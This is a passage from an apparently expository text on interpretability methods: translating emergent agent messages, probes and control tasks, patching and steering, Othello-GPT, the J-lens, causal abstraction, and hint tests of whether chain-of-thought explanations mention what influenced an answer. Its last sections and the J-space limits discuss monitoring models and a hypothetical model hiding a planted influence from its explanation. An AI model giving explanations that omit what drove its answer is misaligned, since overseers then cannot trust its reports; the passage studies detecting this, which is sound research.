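Once a swap test has shown that a receiver uses a message, researchers can ask what the message means. They can tabulate messages against the sender's inputs, substitute one message for another and observe how the receiver responds, or translate the messages into human language.

### Tabulating and substituting

In the clinical game, a researcher could list the symbol sent for each record in a table and see that x goes with poor kidneys. Longer messages are harder to interpret. Lazaridou and Baroni compare the work to linguistic fieldwork among aliens, because nobody knows where one "word" ends and the next begins, and agents may use the same symbol differently in different contexts. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) automates part of this work with an algorithm that looks for recurring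 patterns in the messages.

With latent messages, researchers can look for clusters instead. In *HyLaT* (2026), a system whose agents exchange both text and vectors, the vectors grouped by subject area although nobody had labeled the areas during training. This is evidence of a message's topic but not of its full meaning, since a message about kidneys could mean that they are healthy or that they are failing. Tables and clusters also can't separate properties that always occur together. If all the patients with poor kidneys, and no others, are over 70, x could also mean "over 70".

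Substitution identifies a message's meaning by its effect on what the receiver does. Gazzaev and colleagues gave one agent a slot number and another a table of codes, so the first had to request the right code and the second had to send it back. When the researchers changed the entry in the table, the first agent answered with the new code every time. They argue that researchers can show that the message vectors carry a particular fact without translating them into sentences, and they don't claim that the vectors form a human-readable language. The method can only confirm contrasts that a researcher has thought to test.

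It also leaves open whether x is a report or an instruction. To find out, the clinic could tell the receiver that medicine A has become the safe choice for patients with poor kidneys. The receiver should switch to A if it treats x as a report, and continue with B if it treats x as an instruction. This test would not work on a receiver trained only on the original game, because it could not use the new information.

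Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky (2020), in *Emergent Communication with World Models*, suspected that the usual design encourages the sender to give instructions, because the message directly informs the receiver's choice of action. Their receiver first used the message to predict what it would see later, then acted on that prediction, which the researchers could turn into a picture. In a small maze with a flag at the end of one of two corridors, the pictures showed both the flag and part of the route to it. Only the flag's position changed between games, so the task didn't require the agents to separate the flag from the path.

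### Translating by listener belief

In 2017, most researchers interpreted learned messages by grouping the situations that produced similar ones and naming the groups by hand. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) wanted to automate this in *Translating Neuralese*. Their agents exchanged vectors of 64 numbers, which they called neuralese, and people played the same games in English. Ordinary machine translation learns from paired sentences, but no one speaks both neuralese and English well enough to write the pairs. Messages recorded in the same situation aren't reliable pairs either, because the agent and the person may be saying different things about it.

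Andreas and colleagues proposed that a message and a phrase mean the same if they lead a listener to the same belief about the sender's situation. Write *z* for a message, *x*<sub>a</sub> for what the sender observes and *x*<sub>b</sub> for what the listener observes. The belief is a probability for each possible sender observation:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b)$$

The mismatch between a message *z* and a candidate phrase *z′* is

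$$q(z,z') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{x_a} \beta(z,x_b)\,\log\frac{\beta(z,x_b)}{\beta(z',x_b)}\;\middle|\;z,z'\right]$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The expectation averages this divergence over the contexts in which the message and phrase are likely to occur. The translation is the phrase with the smallest *q*. Bayes' rule gives the beliefs implied by the message from the agent's own message probabilities, and those implied by the phrase from a model of human players' phrases.

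The rival method, which the researchers used as a baseline, picks the phrase people are most likely to say in the situations where the agent sends *z*. An invented case with three sender states shows how the two can disagree. Let a patient's kidney function be poor, reduced or normal, with equal probability, and let the receiver see nothing but the message. The sender transmits x for 80% of patients with poor function and for 10% of patients in each of the other groups. After x, a listener should therefore assign probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Nurses in the same position use three phrases, with these frequencies:

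| Phrase | Poor | Reduced | Normal | Probability of phrase where x occurs | Belief mismatch with x (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Patient ready" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| "Weak kidneys" | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| "Nothing to report" | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.72 |

Matching by situation translates x as "patient ready", which nurses say most often whatever the patient's condition. A listener learns nothing from it and still gives each state a probability of one third. Matching by belief translates x as "weak kidneys". Nurses say this less than half as often as "patient ready" where x occurs, but it leads a listener to probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, very close to those for x.

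A translator could instead choose words that lead listeners to the same actions. Andreas and colleagues rejected this approach with an example. One language has a word for each of three shapes, while another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull the lever that matches the shape's size. The closest translation of "hexagon" is "many", but in this example only "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever. A translator designed to produce the right action would choose "few" and leave the listener with a false belief about the shape.

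Translating by belief also limits how badly the listener can act. In simplified games with one message and rewards between 0 and 1, Andreas and colleagues proved that a listener who makes the best choice given its beliefs loses at most √(2*D*) in expected reward when the mismatch is at most *D* nats. This limit is 0.12 for "weak kidneys" and 0.96 for "patient ready". The second guarantees almost nothing, since the loss can never exceed 1.

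They tested the method on two games in which a listener had to identify a color or a photograph of a bird, and on a driving game in which two cars had to cross paths without seeing each other. They recorded nearly 400 games between people for the driving game. Belief matching beat both baselines on colors and birds, but driving was harder. In the first two columns below, a listener reads a translated message and guesses which of two states the sender was in, so chance is 50%. The last two columns describe games in which an agent played alongside a replayed human driver.

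| Translation | Simulated human guesses agent's state | Agent guesses human's state | Reward | Games completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | 50% | 50% | 1.35 | 64% |
| Matching by situation | 45% | 45% | 1.49 | 67% |
| Matching by belief | 57% | 61% | 1.54 | 67% |
| None needed (same language) | 77% | 85% | 1.93 (two agents) | 71% (two agents) |

A listener who is right 57% of the time has recovered little of what the agents told each other, and the simulated human agreed with real people's guesses only 77% of the time on this task. The criterion is sounder than these driving translations, but it always produces a translation, because some phrase in the list must have the smallest mismatch. If the nurses never said "weak kidneys", the method would choose "patient ready", with a mismatch of 0.66 bits. Published translations should therefore include the mismatch.

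### Agents that succeed on noise

A translator that chooses among human phrases can only describe a message in human concepts, but the agents may not have used any. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found a case of this when they rebuilt a game that Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni had published in 2017. The sender sees photographs of two different things, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and sends one symbol to indicate the target. The receiver sees the photographs in random order and has to pick the target. In a second version, the receiver gets different photographs of the same two things, which should encourage the agents to develop a symbol for "beaver".

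Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the image data with random noise. Agents trained on the first version still succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agents trained on the second version scored 87% on noise, slightly better than their 83% on new photographs under their training conditions. Noise contains no objects, so the symbols could work without standing for concepts such as "beaver". When they swapped the target within a pair of noise inputs, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The sender therefore seems to have been comparing the two inputs, perhaps by something like brightness in one area, instead of naming either.

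Other measurements make it likely that the agents also ignored concepts when they looked at photographs, which their success on noise doesn't prove by itself. The researchers recorded which images each network treated as similar and correlated the results. In successful pairs from the first version, sender and receiver agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.98) but only weakly with the image data they had received (0.33). The sender treated two similar photographs of avocados as unlike each other, and a cabin in a field and a telephone as nearly the same. Two agents can share a way of grouping images that no English word describes, and a table of their symbols could still appear to contain a word for "beaver".

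Agents can also come to agree on symbols without their internal representations becoming more alike. In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), two agents learned to label emotional stimuli with one of nine symbols. Their agreement rose from 0.01 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the similarity between their representations hardly changed. This was because the agents exchanged only symbol numbers, and training on those numbers could not alter the representations.

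### Compositional codes

Messages are easier to read if each part has its own meaning, as in "red triangle". Linguists call this compositionality. The usual measure is topographic similarity, the correlation between how far apart two inputs are and how far apart their messages are, taken over all pairs. Here are two possible codes for patients who differ in kidney function and age:

| Patient | Code 1 | Code 2 |
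|---|---|---|
| Poor kidneys, old | xa | xa |
| Poor kidneys, young | xb | yb |
| Normal kidneys, old | ya | ya |
| Normal kidneys, young | yb | xb |

In code 1, patients who differ in one respect get messages that differ in one symbol, and topographic similarity is 1. Code 2 swaps the young patients' messages, which lowers topographic similarity to −0.5. Both codes give every patient a distinct message, so a receiver can do equally well with either. A researcher who tabulated the first symbol of code 2 against kidney function would find no relation, because x means poor kidneys before a and normal kidneys before b.

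Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, added a stricter measure, positional disentanglement. For a message of *L* symbols it is

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

Here *I* is mutual information, *H*(*s*<sub>j</sub>) is the uncertainty about the symbol in position *j*, and *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> are the two attributes this symbol reveals most about. Code 1 scores 1, while Code 2 scores 0.5 because its second symbol always gives the patient's age and its first symbol reveals nothing by itself.

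Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether agents need a compositional code to describe new combinations, such as a blue circle after training on blue triangles and red circles, as many researchers had assumed. They trained senders to describe objects with two to four attributes and receivers to reconstruct them, and held back 10% of the combinations for testing. At least one measure of compositionality correlated significantly with accuracy on the new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. They used three measures and a 1% significance threshold, so chance alone could produce about that many. But most settings had ten or fewer training runs, too few to reveal a weak relation.

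The spread of scores is better evidence. In one setting, codes with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarity from 0.11 to 0.64. Still, 90% of the codes with positional disentanglement above 0.5 reached at least 80% accuracy on new combinations, while the figure for topographic similarity was 11%. New receivers also learned the more compositional codes faster.

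Chaabouni and colleagues then analyzed one successful code, which used three symbols to describe two attributes with 100 values each. They kept one symbol of each message and shuffled the others among messages. The receiver recovered the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol alone was almost useless. But when they shuffled only the first symbol, the receiver got both attributes right 61% of the time, down from 100%. That symbol resolved ambiguities in the other two, and someone compiling a dictionary of single symbols would have left it out as meaningless. Low scores on these measures therefore show that people will have trouble reading a code, but they are a poor guide to how much it conveys.

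### Fluent translations

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, translated messages without the fixed list of phrases. Their agents played a picture game using six-symbol messages. A translation model learned from those messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no message paired to a caption. Depending on the version of the game, the translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference texts. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07. The same system scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, though it had fewer of those to learn from.

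The model had learned to write captions, so its output reads like a caption regardless of how much information came from the message. One translation described its picture and then added "and a mouse" where there was none. Levy and colleagues suspect that the model added the phrase to bring the sentence to the usual length. A separate score for the match between text and picture was 0.19 for the best version of the game, against 0.15 for untrained agents and 0.29 for human-written captions. By that measure, the best version closed less than a third of the gap between untrained agents and human-written captions.

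Translation scores for the same test pictures were almost uncorrelated between agents trained from different random starting points, so a dictionary for one pair may be useless for another. Codes with higher positional disentanglement also tended to translate worse, although they should be easier to decode by hand. For future work, Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and back into symbols, then using the receiver to test how much of the original survived. If the receiver could still pick the right picture, the English must have kept the information the receiver needed. This check would catch an object missing from the English but might not catch one that the translation invented.

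### From the message to the sender

If further tests confirm that "weak kidneys" is the right translation of x, someone who knows how the sender uses its symbols can infer from x that the patient's kidneys probably work poorly. This doesn't show that the actual receiver draws the same inference, because Andreas and colleagues use the sender's message probabilities to calculate what an ideal listener would believe. A substitution test has to show that the receiver acts accordingly.

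The translation reveals much less about how the sender arrived at x. One sender might work out kidney function from blood results, while another looks for the words "renal ward" at the top of the record. If they send x with the same probability for every record in the clinic, they produce the same beliefs and get the same translation, because the formula depends on the sender only through those probabilities. Records of kidney patients on other wards would expose the shortcut, but two senders could behave identically on every possible record and still reach their messages by different calculations.

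Andreas and colleagues hoped that translation would help people form true beliefs about a system's "computational processes and representational abstractions". Their criterion helps with the abstractions, as far as human phrases can express the distinctions a sender makes, but it cannot identify the processes. Peters and colleagues similarly note that in communication generally, anyone can analyze the utterance, while the steps inside the speaker and listener are hard to measure. In a neural network, researchers can at least record those steps as activations.

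## Testing what activations contain and what the model uses

Software can record every activation behind the choice of medicine B, but nobody can interpret eight million numbers by looking at them. Researchers usually start with a narrow question, such as whether the vector at one layer and position contains information about the state of the patient's kidneys. They can answer that with a probe, but to find out whether the model uses the information, they have to change the vector and see whether the answer changes.

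### Training a probe

The simplest common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and turns the total into a probability:

$$p(\text{poor kidneys}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

If an activation had only two numbers, (2, −1), a probe with weights (1.5, 0.5) and a constant of −0.5 would compute a total of 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from patients whose kidney function is on record and adjusts the probe's weights until it gives high probabilities to the correct labels. The language model's weights stay fixed. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses logistic regression for its detector so that performance depends mainly on the input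 features and not on the power of the classifier.

The choice of layer and position affects what a probe's success means. An early-layer probe at the word "poorly" in the prompt will succeed because the vector there still mostly encodes that word. Success at the last token before the answer is more informative, since attention must have carried the information there. Failure at that token is weak evidence that the model lacks the information, because a later attention layer may still copy it from an earlier position.

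Researchers therefore train separate probes for many layers and positions, but the best of many probes can score well by luck. The clinic's prompt has 1,920 combinations of layer and position. If a researcher trained 1,920 independent probes that were no better than guessing and tested them on 100 patients, half with poor kidney function, the best would score about 67%. Real probes at neighboring layers are not independent, so luck raises the best score less. In either case, researchers can remove this bias by choosing the layer and position on one set of patients and reporting the accuracy on another.

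The test patients should also differ from the training patients in ways that expose shortcuts. If every prompt contains the sentence "this patient's kidneys work poorly", the probe may only have learned to recognize that sentence. Prompts that give blood results instead would reveal this. If everyone with poor kidneys in the training set is over 70, the test set needs young patients with poor kidneys and old ones with healthy kidneys.

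### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can score well on held-out data by learning to compute a property that the network never computed, provided the activations preserve enough of the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much the probe learns by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Random tags have no linguistic basis, so the probe can succeed on this control task only by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

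| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish these probes. The large one could memorize nearly everything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a classifier during training, was the usual way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably help. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make each word's identity easier to recover.

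Suppose each record in the clinic names one of several hundred diagnoses, and each diagnosis appears in many records. The researcher tosses a coin for every diagnosis and gives all its records the resulting label. If a large probe scores 92% on real kidney function and 85% on the coin-toss labels, its selectivity is 7 points, and it might have succeeded mostly by memorizing diagnoses. If a smaller probe scores 88% and 52%, its selectivity is 36 points. Guessing would give 50% on the coin-toss labels, so the smaller probe can hardly memorize, and its 88% is better evidence than the larger probe's 92%. The coin-toss labels have to be assigned to something that recurs, such as a diagnosis, because with a separate toss for each patient, every probe would score about 50% on new patients and the control wouldn't show which probes can memorize.

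The right control depends on the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, a November 2026 paper, used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would rescue an answer when patched into another run. States at early positions rescued answers more often than those at late positions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. To rule that out, the researchers trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the layers studied beat their controls.

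*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but criticizes this one. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best solution is therefore pure memorization, which makes the control unlike any real linguistic task. This is a good reason not to treat selectivity as a measure of how much linguistic knowledge a network has. Selectivity is still useful as a warning about probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it for that purpose. The survey says low selectivity leaves open whether the property is present, rather than showing that it is missing. Hewitt and Liang's results support this, because the probes with selectivities of 4.5 and 26.0 examined the same activations.

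### Ablation, patching and steering

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers rely on three kinds of intervention.

Ablation removes something from an activation. If *v* is a direction of length one that seems to carry kidney function, the researcher can subtract the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v$$

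If the model needs the information along *v*, its preference for medicine B should weaken. Steering instead adds a multiple of *v* to the activation, *h*′ = *h* + *αv*. The researcher then checks whether the model starts to choose medicine B for a patient with normal kidneys.

Patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with the corresponding activation from another input. The clinic would write two prompts that differ only in kidney function, leaving the senior doctor out of both. The "clean" prompt describes poor kidneys and the "corrupted" prompt normal ones. The researcher scores each run by the log-probability of B minus the log-probability of A, then reruns the corrupted prompt with one vector copied from the clean run. The result is usually reported as a recovery:

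$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}$$

If the clean score is 3, the corrupted score −1 and the patched score 2, recovery is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference between the runs. The same information passes through many layers in turn, so patches at several of them might each recover 0.75. Recovery therefore doesn't measure what fraction of the kidney information the vector holds.

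The recovery figure also depends on the scale. If A and B are the only possible answers, scores of 3, −1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88% for B, and recovery measured in probabilities is 0.90. A recovery figure reported without its scale is hard to compare with others.

Further patches can test what caused the effect. If it was the kidney information, a vector from a different patient with poor kidneys should recover about as much, and one from a different patient with normal kidneys should recover almost nothing. Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the model depends on that vector. The two directions can give different results. If a second route also carries the kidney information, the clean run may keep its score of 3 after the patch, even though the vector normally contributes to the answer.

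### Othello-GPT

The best-known case of probing followed by intervention uses the board game Othello, in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves without showing it a board or any rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. It could have done this by learning surface patterns in the move names or by keeping track of the board.

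The researchers trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Both networks had processed the same moves, so the lower error rate did not come from the probe computing the board by itself.

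To test whether Othello-GPT used this board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified a chosen square differently. They then let the remaining layers run and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce. These results are much better evidence that the model uses the board than a general drop in performance would be, because the rules of Othello determine in advance which moves should appear and disappear.

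The linear probes did poorly because of how the discs were labeled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes then classified over 99% of squares correctly in the later layers, so the activations already contained the board state in a simple form that the original linear probes had missed. Black discs belong to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so recovering their color means combining ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. With the new labels, the researchers could change the model's representation of the board by simply adding a vector to the activations.

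### Reading activations through the vocabulary

The Othello researchers knew to look for 64 squares, each in one of three states. Someone examining a large language model usually has no such list. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues used the model's vocabulary as the list. They worked mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

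Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change in an activation would affect what the model goes on to write. The Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it gives the change in each number of a final-layer vector for a small change in each number of an earlier vector. The researchers averaged it over token positions *t*, over the same and all later positions *t*′, and over 1,000 prompts:

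$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation at layer *ℓ* by this matrix, then applying the model's usual normalization and unembedding, gives a score for every token. The few highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. In the clinic's model they might be "kidney", "toxic" and "caution". Averaging is meant to separate what the activation makes the model more likely to say across many contexts from its effect in one prompt. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no labeled examples.

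The lens also gives each token a direction in a layer's activations. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the points that can be made by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It isn't a dedicated set of neurons, and the J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of its variance. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain, but they take no position on whether the model has experiences.

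### Causal tests of the J-space

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped pairs of them. Suppose an activation has components of 4 along "spider" and 1 along "ant", and the two directions are perpendicular. The swap changes the components to 1 and 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Given a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Sonnet 4.5 normally continues with "8", but after the swap it wrote "6". The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

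Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8"), which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the concept swap changed the answer directly because the "spider" direction already contained some of "8".

Because the J-lens is derived from effects on output, its directions can be expected to influence what a model says. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also derived concept vectors without the lens, by averaging activations. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, then swapped each part separately.

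| Test | J-lens directions | J-space part of the vector | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model was told to think of: target reaches the top five outputs | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions: target answer comes first | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The J-space part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance in the naming test and about 10–15% in the other test. When the researchers held the relevant J-space components fixed, so that later layers could not restore the concept there, the remainder's success rate on two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%. A small share of the activation therefore accounted for most of the effect. Training a probe for accuracy would not have favored that share.

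An experiment with Spanish passages shows more clearly than any of these that information can be present in a model without being used for a given task. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish. The direction affected some tasks but not others, so anyone claiming that a model "uses" some information needs to specify the task.

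When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when it was asked for the length of a line, and it answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed that answer to "65" but didn't move the line breaks. The model must have been tracking length in some other form while it wrote.

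### What the J-space leaves out

A concept missing from the J-space may still drive the answer. If the clinic's model had learned to favor senior doctors automatically, that preference might never appear in the lens. Partly for this reason, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch a misbehaving model. They also find the readouts largely meaningless in the first third of the network, and can't say whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to find it.

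The lens has one direction per token, so it splits multi-token concepts into pieces. It also lists concepts without relating them, so a readout containing "kidney", "A" and "B" would not show which medicine the kidneys clear. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) addressed the first problem in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. Their method takes a fragment from the lens, such as "black", has the model propose complete concepts, such as "black hole", and scores each proposal against the original activation. On 2,400 questions with a known intermediate concept, the version built on the J-lens ranked that concept in the top ten for 36.6% of questions, averaged over five models. The bottleneck was proposing the right concept. When the researchers supplied it, the scoring step ranked it in the top ten for at least 80% of questions.

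Outside researchers could check the J-space before publication, and their assessments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, also co-wrote the second Othello paper. His team repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Swapping directions had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The team reproduced the multilingual results but not the poetry or arithmetic results, though Nanda thinks that mistakes by his team or the weaker model could explain this.

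On two-step questions, swapping the answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors are related. If so, swapping France for China could change the capital the model gives without any second step of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues had ruled this out for Sonnet by comparing layers, but the Qwen result shows that the check has to be repeated for each model and set of questions. Nanda still found the evidence for a working store of intermediate concepts convincing. He expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses that other methods can test.

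### Activations outside their normal range

The results of interventions can also be misleading. Suppose the component along the kidney direction lies between 4 and 6 for every patient. Ablating it sets it to 0, a value no patient's record would produce. If the model then stops choosing B, it may have lost the kidney information, or the later layers may be malfunctioning on input unlike anything in training. Setting the component to its average of 5 instead removes the difference between patients and avoids the extreme value.

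Patching can produce a combination of activations that would rarely arise naturally, even when each component stays within its range. For example, a patched vector may carry "poor kidneys" into a prompt where every other position indicates normal kidneys. Comparing the patch with random directions of the same size helps show whether its effect depends on its content or only on the disturbance.

Researchers choose how strongly to steer, and a strong enough push in almost any direction will change the model's output. In another experiment on Qwen, Nanda's team found that the lens showed Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" when sentences were ambiguous. Steering away from these tokens made the model miss puns and wordplay more often, even though the researchers had limited the strength to keep its text coherent. Ablating the same directions did very little. Nanda considers the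 steering result decent evidence that the directions have a causal role, but he doesn't rule out that steering partly just damaged the model.

The effects of steering are harder to interpret in long answers. Steering against a word's direction makes the model less likely to write that word, and everything it writes afterward depends on the text so far. A change in behavior several sentences later might therefore come from the missing word rather than directly from the altered activation. Measuring the next token avoids this problem.

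### Patches that wake an unused path

A patch can also restore the right answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* This could happen in an invented network with three internal numbers. The first and third both track kidney function, and the second is always 0. The score for medicine B is the third number plus twice the second, so the first has no effect on the output, and the second would have a strong effect if it changed. The network normally uses only the third.

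| Run | First number (no effect) | Second number (always 0) | Third number (used) | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: poor kidneys | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted: normal kidneys | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patched along the first two together | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The patch acts on a diagonal direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The clean and corrupted runs differ along that direction because their first numbers differ. Copying the clean value into the corrupted run raises both numbers by 1, and the second number then raises the score to 1. Recovery is perfect, although the third number, which the network uses, still indicates normal kidneys. Patching the third number alone would also recover everything, but patching the first or second alone would recover nothing. It is therefore useful to check a successful direction by patching its parts separately.

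Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, including on a task where the model must work out who received an object. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it would also cover explanations that researchers find intuitive and want to keep. They attributed the cases in language models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. The invented network shows that the problem is possible in principle. Researchers still dispute how often it spoils real studies, but *Parasite Features* (2026) gives reason to take it seriously. In its experiments, researchers found directions that imitated a proposed variable by linking features that had no causal connection. With a more flexible search, they could even find a feature for the gender of a sentence's subject that appeared to control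 whether the verb was singular or plural.

### When almost any algorithm fits

Researchers often want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm, such as "find out which medicine the kidneys clear, then choose the other if the kidneys are poor", and not only that one piece of information matters. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) set out a theory for testing such claims. Researchers look for the part of the network's activations that corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. They then swap a variable's value between two inputs, make the corresponding swap in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. The share of swaps for which the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

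Most studies restrict the map to linear functions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can link any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. The map can therefore identify the input from the activation, carry out the algorithm's steps itself, and select a new activation that makes the network give the required output. Such a link doesn't show that the network carries out those steps.

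In experiments, Sutter and colleagues linked an algorithm for working out who received an object to untrained language models with random weights, and reached 100% accuracy. The method also linked the algorithm to the smallest trained models in their study, which couldn't do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) places the result in an older debate about whether one can read any computation into any physical system. Requiring the right causes and effects doesn't block such readings if any map between the computation and the system is allowed, although philosophers had presumed it would.

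The theorem no longer applies if the map is kept linear, as Sutter and colleagues agree. But a linear map finds only information stored in linear form, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information in other ways. *Parasite Features* also found its spurious variables with linear maps. The paper still recommends trying more flexible maps, along with harder tasks, when simple maps fail, because even when a linear map finds a spurious feature, the real one may exist in a form that the map cannot capture.

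Hewitt and Liang faced the same trade-off with probes, and their remedy of comparing against a control also applies here. If a map scores 100% on a network with random weights, its 100% on the trained network is not evidence of what that network learned. The result is more persuasive when a simple map succeeds on the trained network and fails on the random one. Sutter and colleagues observed a trend in this direction, with simpler maps achieving a perfect match as training went on.

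An unrestricted map could fit either account of the clinic case, that the model checks clearance or that it picks the medicine named last, because both predict B on ordinary prompts. The researcher would do better to choose a simple map first, fit it to ordinary prompts, and keep it fixed while testing rewritten prompts for which the two accounts predict different answers.

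## Testing whether an explanation names what influenced the answer

Researchers can test some explanations without looking inside the model. They plant an influence in the prompt, check that it changed the answer, and see whether the explanation mentions it. The planted influence is usually a hint that a particular answer is correct, so the method is called a hint test.

### The steps of a hint test

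Suppose the clinic asks about a patient with poor kidneys and leaves the senior doctor out of the prompt. The model answers B, and the clinic records the answer. The clinic then adds a sentence saying that the senior doctor prefers A and asks again. If the model still answers B, the clinic sets the case aside. If the model switches to A, the clinic keeps the case and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the doctor's preference. Over many patients,

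$$\text{mention rate}=\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer whose explanation mentions the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

The hint has to favor an answer other than the model's first answer, B. If it had favored B, as the doctor's preference did in the clinic's original prompt, there would have been no switch to examine.

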